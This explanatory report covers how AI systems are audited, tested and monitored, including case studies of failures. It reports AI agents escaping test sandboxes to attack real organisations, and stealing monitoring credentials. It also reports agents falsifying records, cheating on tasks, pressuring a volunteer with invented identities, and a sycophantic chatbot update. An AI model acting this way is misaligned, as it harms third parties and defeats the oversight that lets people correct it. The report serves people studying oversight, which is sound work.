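The insurer could give the work to its internal audit department. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) uses "internal audit" to mean a specific team that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance. The team reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, and is independent of senior management. An engineer who checks a colleague's work is also "internal", but does not have the same reporting line or independence.

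Schuett argues that the companies developing the most advanced AI should adopt internal audit from other industries. An internal audit team could identify ineffective risk management and give the board a more accurate picture than managers do. Employees would also have somewhere to report dangers. But the team slows work down, senior managers may gain influence over it, and its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices. Schuett cites research that associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those studies did not examine AI developers, and the association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good internal auditors.

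Companies also have to decide who does the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats staffing as a balance between protecting secrets and preserving independence. The insurer's auditors, who may know a lot about claims but nothing about language models, could bring in a specialist for the technical part and keep responsibility for the conclusion.

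A hired outside firm is more independent of the insurer's management, but it still wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other industries often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. A firm that audited only five leading AI developers, for equal fees, would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and call for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that do not make them depend on the companies they audit.

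They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Few people have the right skills, and strict rules would exclude many of them. As a compromise, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

Uninvited researchers choose their own questions and publish what they like. In the Gender Shades study, researchers compared how often commercial face-analysis systems misjudged people's gender across groups defined by gender and skin tone. They credit the work with leading three major suppliers to reduce the differences substantially. A researcher could write to the insurer's assistant in Spanish and English and compare the answers, but this would not show whether anyone retests the fixes. Researchers usually have to wait until a product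 is public, and they may not notice when the company changes it. Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate.

The words "internal" and "external" are a poor guide to how independent an auditor is. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including an outside firm that the company hires, while Schuett would call the same firm external. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's own audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. Anyone reading an audit report needs to know who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see and who could change the text.

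How independent the insurer's auditor must be depends on who will rely on the conclusion. An internal auditor who reports to the board can tell the directors whether staff retest fixes. Customers have more reason to want an outside firm to check the promise on the website, since the directors benefit from that promise. A regulator that suspects the insurer of hiding failures needs someone with the legal power to demand records.

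### Grades of confidence for AI developers

A reader of an audit also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, verify more for themselves at the higher levels, and can rule out serious deception at the top level.

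| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditors | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | A three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, decision records, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rule | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
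| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages | No undisclosed training of a model above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

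They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally, and level 2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They counted the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and assessments were one-off snapshots.

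The cost figures are loose estimates. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from the proposal. But the levels make it harder to oversell an audit, because each one comes with a list of what the auditors could have missed. If the insurer's supplier says an outsider has audited its model, the insurer can ask whether the auditor spent three weeks sending the model questions or six months reading decision records.

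The proposed safeguard against leaks is to have auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or devices, under a non-disclosure agreement, as buyers do before a merger. An auditor may also need to run tests that the company cannot watch, so that the company does not train its model on them.

### Undefined independence

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, and agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships and have their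 work independently reviewed.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, and strict qualifications could keep cheaper competitors out. But the gap Desai describes is real, and other writers without that financial interest make similar recommendations. New York City's law on hiring software includes a definition, so it offers evidence on whether a definition is enough.

### New York City's hiring audits

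Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped use or develop the tool, and must have no employment relationship with its seller and no financial interest in the company under audit.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The city requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

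For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched as job seekers would for employers' audit reports and the notices employers must give applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

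The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, although nobody can say by how much. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These employers had a motive to withhold a low ratio, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination. The reports also left out 20 percent of the ratios because the groups were too small a share of the data, and most of those ratios concerned indigenous people.

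The study covered employers that recruit from one university, in the law's first months, so its figures may not hold for other employers or later years.

The criteria also have weaknesses. For tools that give candidates a score, the city's measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the 50 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. An honest and fully independent auditor would still report a ratio of 1.0.

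The city also left much to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the required calculation, on the grounds that mathematical measures cannot capture every effect of bias. An employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

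In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also phoned test complaints in to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

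The Comptroller's staff checked the quality of the department's reviews by repeating them. The department's records showed only that someone had reviewed each company, just as the insurer's files show only that each fix was retested. The 17 are potential violations, and the count does not show how many of the 32 companies they involved.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that some of the potential violations concerned the auditors' independence. Defining independence, as Desai recommends, therefore did not ensure it, and someone also has to check that auditors meet the definition. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these bias audits and DLA Piper advises employers on them, so both benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources.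 It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations.

Weak follow-up also occurs outside New York. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some of the audits led to changes such as a redesigned product or a new policy. The papers came from computing conferences, so they are weak evidence of how often confidential audits lead companies to make repairs. Still, the finding is a reason for the insurer's board to set a date for repairs when it commissions the audit.

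### Could continuous checks replace periodic audits?

Periodic audits go out of date. If the auditor reports in January and the supplier changes the model in February, a conclusion about the assistant's accuracy may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues write that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Software can also examine far more records than a person can. An auditor who samples 60 payments above $500 has to estimate how many of all such payments lack an approval. A program that compares every payment with the approval records each night can list all the unapproved ones. When the rule is simple and the data are reliable, the nightly check is clearly better than a yearly sample.

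The program can apply only the rule it was given. If staff split a $900 payment into two of $450, neither needs an approval, and the program will report full compliance. It will also accept an approval that an employee gave after two seconds without opening the file. An auditor who interviews the employees and reads some of the claims might discover both problems.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software that automates New York's bias calculations, which their company offers to employers. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they report similar problems with the reliability of the data, the demographic groups included and the measures used. Calculating the same ratio more often would not solve these problems.

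Independence also depends on who controls the software. If the insurer can change the rule or switch off the program, the results are monitoring data, not an independent conclusion. If the auditor builds the program and the insurer comes to rely on it to catch missing approvals, the auditor will be judging its own work the following year.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change daily. Each certificate would name the model version and settings on which it depends, and would lapse or drop a level after an important change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an important change. If the insurer edits the assistant's instructions every week and every edit counts, the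 certificate will lapse weekly, but if no edit counts, it could remain valid after the edits have turned the assistant into something quite different from what the auditor examined.

Some commercial services already fall between a yearly audit and a continuous one. Desai describes a joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

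The nightly comparison of the insurer's payments can replace the yearly sample of 60. The auditor can use the time saved to test the comparison itself, by entering a few unapproved payments in a copy of the system and checking whether anyone receives an alert. The auditor can also look for payments just below $500 that belong to the same claim.

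## What has happened when one practice was relied on to do another's work?

In several documented failures, a company had working checks but relied on one for an answer it could not provide. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which give dates and describe what people knew at the time.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Specialists call this behaviour sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

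A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. The company ran prepared tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The test scores were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. None of the release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the staff's unease and launched the update.

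A larger A/B test might not have helped. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test. The insurer would have the same problem if it trained its assistant on customers' ratings and then used those ratings to approve it. An assistant that told everyone they were covered would score well until customers made claims and learned that they weren't covered.

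OpenAI found the problem within days by monitoring early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but the update had already reached all its intended users.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It had previously used tests for faults such as deception mostly to track progress, and they had not directly blocked a launch. The company promised that such faults could now stop a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

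### Faults outside the model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Three faults in the software and computers that run the models had caused the decline. The first appeared on August 5 and sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. Software changes on August 25 and 26 introduced the other two. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

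Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It made its main corrections between September 2 and 12. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives several reasons why these checks failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations did not detect the decline in quality. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between computing platforms, which made the complaints look unrelated.

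The insurer's own test would probably have missed the first fault too. Suppose misdirected requests produced wrong answers 5 percent of the time instead of 1.5 percent. With 16 percent of requests misdirected, the overall error rate would rise to about 2.1 percent, a change that a test of 1,000 questions could easily miss. With 0.8 percent misdirected, it would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points. But the fault affected some users much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Those users had a run of poor answers and good reason to complain, while the average hardly changed.

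Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. Businesses that bought the model through other companies were affected differently, with misdirected requests peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's. A deployer that read about the problem would still have had to check whether its own system was affected.

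### Hospitals and a supplier's sepsis model

A deployer may also rely on its supplier's tests instead of running its own. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

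The warning came from outside researchers, who measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 from these outside studies. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may have done well in Epic's own tests by reflecting those suspicions.

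Epic released a second version in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 227,091 visits at four health systems. After the switch, the first version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
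| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, but most of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The comparison also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before the results of a standard blood test were available. It therefore does not show how well the model works for these patients.

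The response took years. Epic replaced the model four years after its release. In August 2025, it reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. The researchers could publish their results, but each hospital had to decide whether to act on them.

### Misuse after release

Monitoring can also catch deliberate misuse that earlier safeguards failed to prevent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company's threat intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse, identified and disrupted. Anthropic calls its preventive measures generally effective but acknowledges that criminals and other attackers keep looking for ways around them.

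A request that seems harmless alone may look different beside the same customer's other requests, so investigators who can see a pattern of use have evidence that a single test conversation does not contain. The case shows that such a team can catch a serious campaign, but not what share of campaigns it catches, since Anthropic can report only those it has noticed.

### Tests that reached real systems

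Developers test how well a model can attack computers by giving it exercises in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. They often switch off the safeguards that protect the public, because those would hide the model's full ability. The model under test can therefore be more dangerous than the product customers use, and the monitoring of that product does not cover the test.

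In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in this way reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models ran as agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, carried out the investigation.

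The break-in took place between July 11 and 13, but the first warnings came weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff, who traced it to a cybersecurity test | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
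| July 4–5 | A shared software service failed under the agents' activity | Security staff | They rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew of; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Hugging Face | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Security staff | They began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

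OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the break-in. The staff who received it found the right source, but they may have thought that scanning a network was an expected part of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building tools to stop tests across the company quickly, and extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing.

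OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors for a review of past runs. If the new system benefited from that work, the estimate is weak evidence of how it would handle a different incident.

A check of the test questions might also have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. OpenAI could have asked specialists to confirm that each of the 198 tasks had a solution. It could not have just deleted them all, because a test of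 advanced ability needs some tasks that no model has solved yet.

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, identified the three cases the next day and notified the organisations it could reach on July 27. The earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organisations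 Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

The search had missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, often continued its attack despite clearer signs that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. The same reasoning would have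 misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the exercise itself. Such monitoring could have shortened the three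 days before anyone noticed.

### Checks for a test environment

The agents reached the internet in a different way in each incident. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them, Anthropic's partner had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened one on purpose. A stronger barrier might have stopped OpenAI's agents but would have made no difference to AISI's exercise. Live monitoring could have helped in all three incidents if someone had the authority to stop the test and used it.

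Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had expanded its monitoring of employees' AI coding agents, but generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. It now asks outside testers who work with less protected models to do the following:

- confirm before every test that the environment is isolated, and first let the model try to escape under close supervision
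- make sure that each task has a solution
- state what the model may and may not do, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a description of the environment
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond its limits

The system under test must also be unable to interfere with the monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. An investigator needs a second record, such as a network log on a separate machine, to detect such falsification.

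These precautions can make tests less accurate. AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. A monitor that ends runs by mistake has a similar effect. But better-behaved models cannot yet replace the precautions. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better against real targets.

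The insurer's tests are much less dangerous, but some of the same checks apply. If someone connects the red team's copy of the assistant to the real bank during an update, the next successful attack will make a real payment. Before each exercise, a tester should propose a $1 payment and confirm that no money moves. The insurer also needs an alert if the copy messages a real customer, and a person who can switch the copy off.

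### What published cases leave out

Companies decide much of what outsiders learn about their failures. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove information that was not public. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the explanation of why the early warnings did not stop the tests comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also acknowledged a concern that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

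The conditions vary between reviews. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

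Well-known cases are also a small part of the total. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Successes are even harder to find, because a company that cancels a bad update doesn't have to explain it to the public. One exception is Anthropic's account of a February 2026 training run in which staff noticed that a model was learning to cheat on its tasks. The company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises.

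In hindsight, the missing check looks more obvious than it was. Suppose the insurer's testers feel uneasy about 20 of 100 updates, and four of those turn out badly, along with one of the other 80. Someone who reads the reports on the five failures will see that testers had doubts before four of them, and may conclude that such doubts should always stop a release. That rule would have prevented four failures but also blocked 16 good updates. It may still be worth having if failures are serious enough, but the five reports aren't enough to decide that, because they leave out the good updates. OpenAI likewise does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

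None of these accounts compares companies that oversee AI in different ways, so they cannot show which combination of practices works best. A fair comparison would have to count incidents in the same way at every company, include companies that reported none, and adjust for some companies running riskier systems. It would also have to correct for differences in detection, because a company that monitors closely finds more of its own failures and could look worse than one that hardly monitors.

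In the table, "not described" means only that the accounts cited here do not describe the practice.

| Case | Routine testing | Red teaming or other open-ended testing | Monitoring | Audit or outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good scores, but no test for sycophancy | Expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched anyway | Revealed the problem within three days of the first release | Not described |
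| Claude quality, 2025 | Missed the faults | Spot checks missed the faults | Users complained from early August; Anthropic began its investigation late that month | Not described |
| Epic sepsis model, from 2018 | Hospitals often relied on the supplier's tests | Not described | Not described | Outside researchers found poor performance |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not described | Not described | Anthropic's team identified and disrupted it | Not described |
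| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | The test was the source of the harm | Not described | Staff let the test continue after an alert on June 27; another on July 19 led them to stop it | METR and Redwood investigated afterwards, within set limits |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | The tests were the source of the harm | Audits of the models before release gave no warning of such severe behaviour | Missed the incidents for months | Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for a review |
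| AISI's cybersecurity test, 2026 | The test was the source of the incident | Not described | General security monitoring caught it after three days | AISI planned a review by METR |

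## When should each practice take place, and what do laws require?

A company can run checks at fixed intervals, after events that could make earlier results out of date, or continuously. For example, it might schedule an audit every January, run a check when a new model version arrives, and keep an alert running for suspicious payments.

If the insurer tests its assistant only in January, a fault that appears in February could last eleven months. If it tests only after changes, it will miss faults caused by changes nobody told it about. Continuous checks can catch both kinds of fault, but the insurer cannot afford to have specialists attack the assistant every day. Most practices therefore need more than one trigger. Monitoring is mainly continuous. Routine testing and red teaming should mainly follow changes, but should also happen by a set date if no change has prompted them. Audits mainly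 happen on a schedule, partly because an auditor needs enough records to sample, but a serious incident is a good reason to bring one forward.

### Changes that call for new checks

| Change | Example at the insurer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | Run the full test, all regression tests and fresh red-team attacks, since any behaviour may have changed |
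| New instructions | The product team asks for shorter answers | Run the full test and look for missing exceptions; add red teaming if the edit affects payments or identity checks |
| New data source | The document search starts to include repairers' websites | Test questions about the new material; red team it, since outsiders could hide instructions there |
| New tool or permission | The approval limit rises from $500 to $2,000 | Red team everything the new permission allows, and test the remaining controls |
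| New group of users | Brokers start to use the assistant for their clients | Write test cases with brokers; red team the identity checks, since brokers have honest reasons to ask for other people's records |
| Incident | The assistant reads one customer's claims history to another | Add a regression test, look for the same fault elsewhere and attack the repair |

A new permission is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. If the approval limit rises from $500 to $2,000, the invoice attack will succeed as often as before, but the company could lose four times as much on one unreviewed payment.

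Small edits need a lighter procedure. If the product team changes the instructions every week, the insurer can run automatic tests after each edit and keep red teaming for changes that let the assistant do something new, reach new information or serve new people. Small edits can also add up. If ten edits each lowered the assistant's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, together they would reduce it from 98.5 to 96.5 percent and add 400 wrong answers a day. A test of 1,000 questions could not distinguish any one of these losses from chance, so the test team should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one, as with the weekly fixed questions.

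Events outside the company can have the same effect as a change to the system. A court may reinterpret a common policy term, or a researcher may publish a new way to attack AI assistants. These events will not appear in the insurer's change records, so someone has to watch for them.

### When the supplier changes the model without notice

Change-based checks work only if the insurer knows about the change. Suppose the supplier replaces the model but keeps the same product name. The insurer's own instructions, documents and filter have not changed, so nothing prompts a new test. Customers now talk to a model that the insurer has never examined, and management still relies on the old model's score of 985.

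The insurer can reduce this risk by asking for a fixed, dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one. But a fixed version does not rule out faults in the computers that run it, such as those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Suppliers also retire old versions, and the insurer then has to move to a new one by the supplier's deadline. If the full test takes a week, red teaming two weeks, repairs and retests two more, and a release to 1 percent of customers another week, the insurer needs six weeks even when nothing serious goes wrong. It might ask the supplier to keep both versions available for ten weeks. With only four weeks, it would have to skip some checks or hand the riskiest topics to employees.

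A supplier cannot always give advance notice. If it discovers a dangerous weakness, it may have to change the model the same day, and the insurer would probably want it to. The contract can allow emergency changes but require the supplier to announce them within a day. The insurer also needs a regular check, such as its weekly run of 100 fixed questions, to catch changes that the supplier fails to announce.

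### How long to wait between checks

Suppose an unannounced change is equally likely on any day, and the insurer checks every *T* days. If a check always detects the change, the fault lasts *T*/2 days on average before the insurer notices it. If each check has only a probability *d* of detecting it, the average becomes

*T* (1/*d* − 1/2)

If a fault adds 200 wrong answers a day, a weekly check that always detects it would allow about 700 wrong answers on average before the fault is found. A weekly check that detects it half the time would allow about 2,100, so making a check more sensitive can help as much as running it more often.

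The insurer can also weigh the cost of checking against the cost of delay. Let *C* be the cost of one check, *λ* the number of harmful unannounced changes per day, and *h* the harm that each one does per day until the insurer detects it. If the check is reliable, the average daily cost is

*C*/*T* + *λhT*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when

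*T* = √(2*C* / (*λh*))

Suppose a run of the 100 fixed questions costs $200, the supplier makes two harmful unannounced changes a year, and each adds 200 wrong answers a day at an average cost of $10. The best interval between runs is about six days. The full test of 1,000 questions needs more staff time. If it cost $2,000 and were the only check, the best interval would be 19 days. Since the weekly check should detect most large changes first, the insurer can run the full test less often than every 19 days.

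These inputs are guesses, and the insurer will not know how often its supplier makes harmful changes until it has kept records for a year or more. Because of the square root, errors in the inputs change the best interval less than proportionally. If harmful changes are four times as frequent as the insurer assumed, the best interval only halves, to three days.

### A schedule for the insurer

Practitioners told NIST that they had not settled how often to monitor AI systems, and there is no settled frequency for testing, red teaming or audits either. In the schedule below, "judgement" means that no evidence determines the interval, so another company could reasonably choose a different one.

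| Activity | When | Reason | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | Continuously | A serious failure can happen in any conversation | Follows from the risk |
| Comparison of payments with approvals | Every night | The insurer holds payments for a day, so it can still stop a bad one | Follows from the one-day hold |
| Review of 200 conversations | Every day | Common errors show up within days | Judgement, limited by staff |
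| 100 fixed questions, 20 times each | Every week | They may reveal changes the supplier did not announce | Judgement, with the rough calculation above |
| Regression tests | After every change, including small edits | They are cheap, and old faults can return | Judgement |
| Full test of 1,000 questions | Before release, after each major change and at least every three months | Small edits add up, and some questions need replacing | Judgement |
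| Red teaming of the affected part | Before a new model, tool, permission or user group goes live, and after a serious incident | Attackers can use a new weakness from the first day | Judgement |
| Full red-team exercise with some new testers | Every year | Attack methods change, and the same testers tend to repeat themselves | Judgement |
| Practice at switching off functions and returning customers to employees | Every six months, once just before the storm season | Trained employees move to other jobs | Judgement |
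| Internal audit of findings, approvals and monitoring | Every year, and after a serious incident | A year provides enough records to sample | Judgement |
| Review of this schedule | Every year, and after any failure it should have caught | Experience will show which intervals were wrong | Judgement |

A change to the system may prompt a full test shortly before a scheduled one. If the insurer ran the full test on March 20 because of a new model, it gains little by running it again on March 31. The three-month interval can restart from the last full test, provided the system has not changed since.

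### What binds whom, and from when

Laws set few of these intervals. More often, they require a company to have a procedure and let the company decide how often to use it.

| Practice | Rule | Who must follow it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
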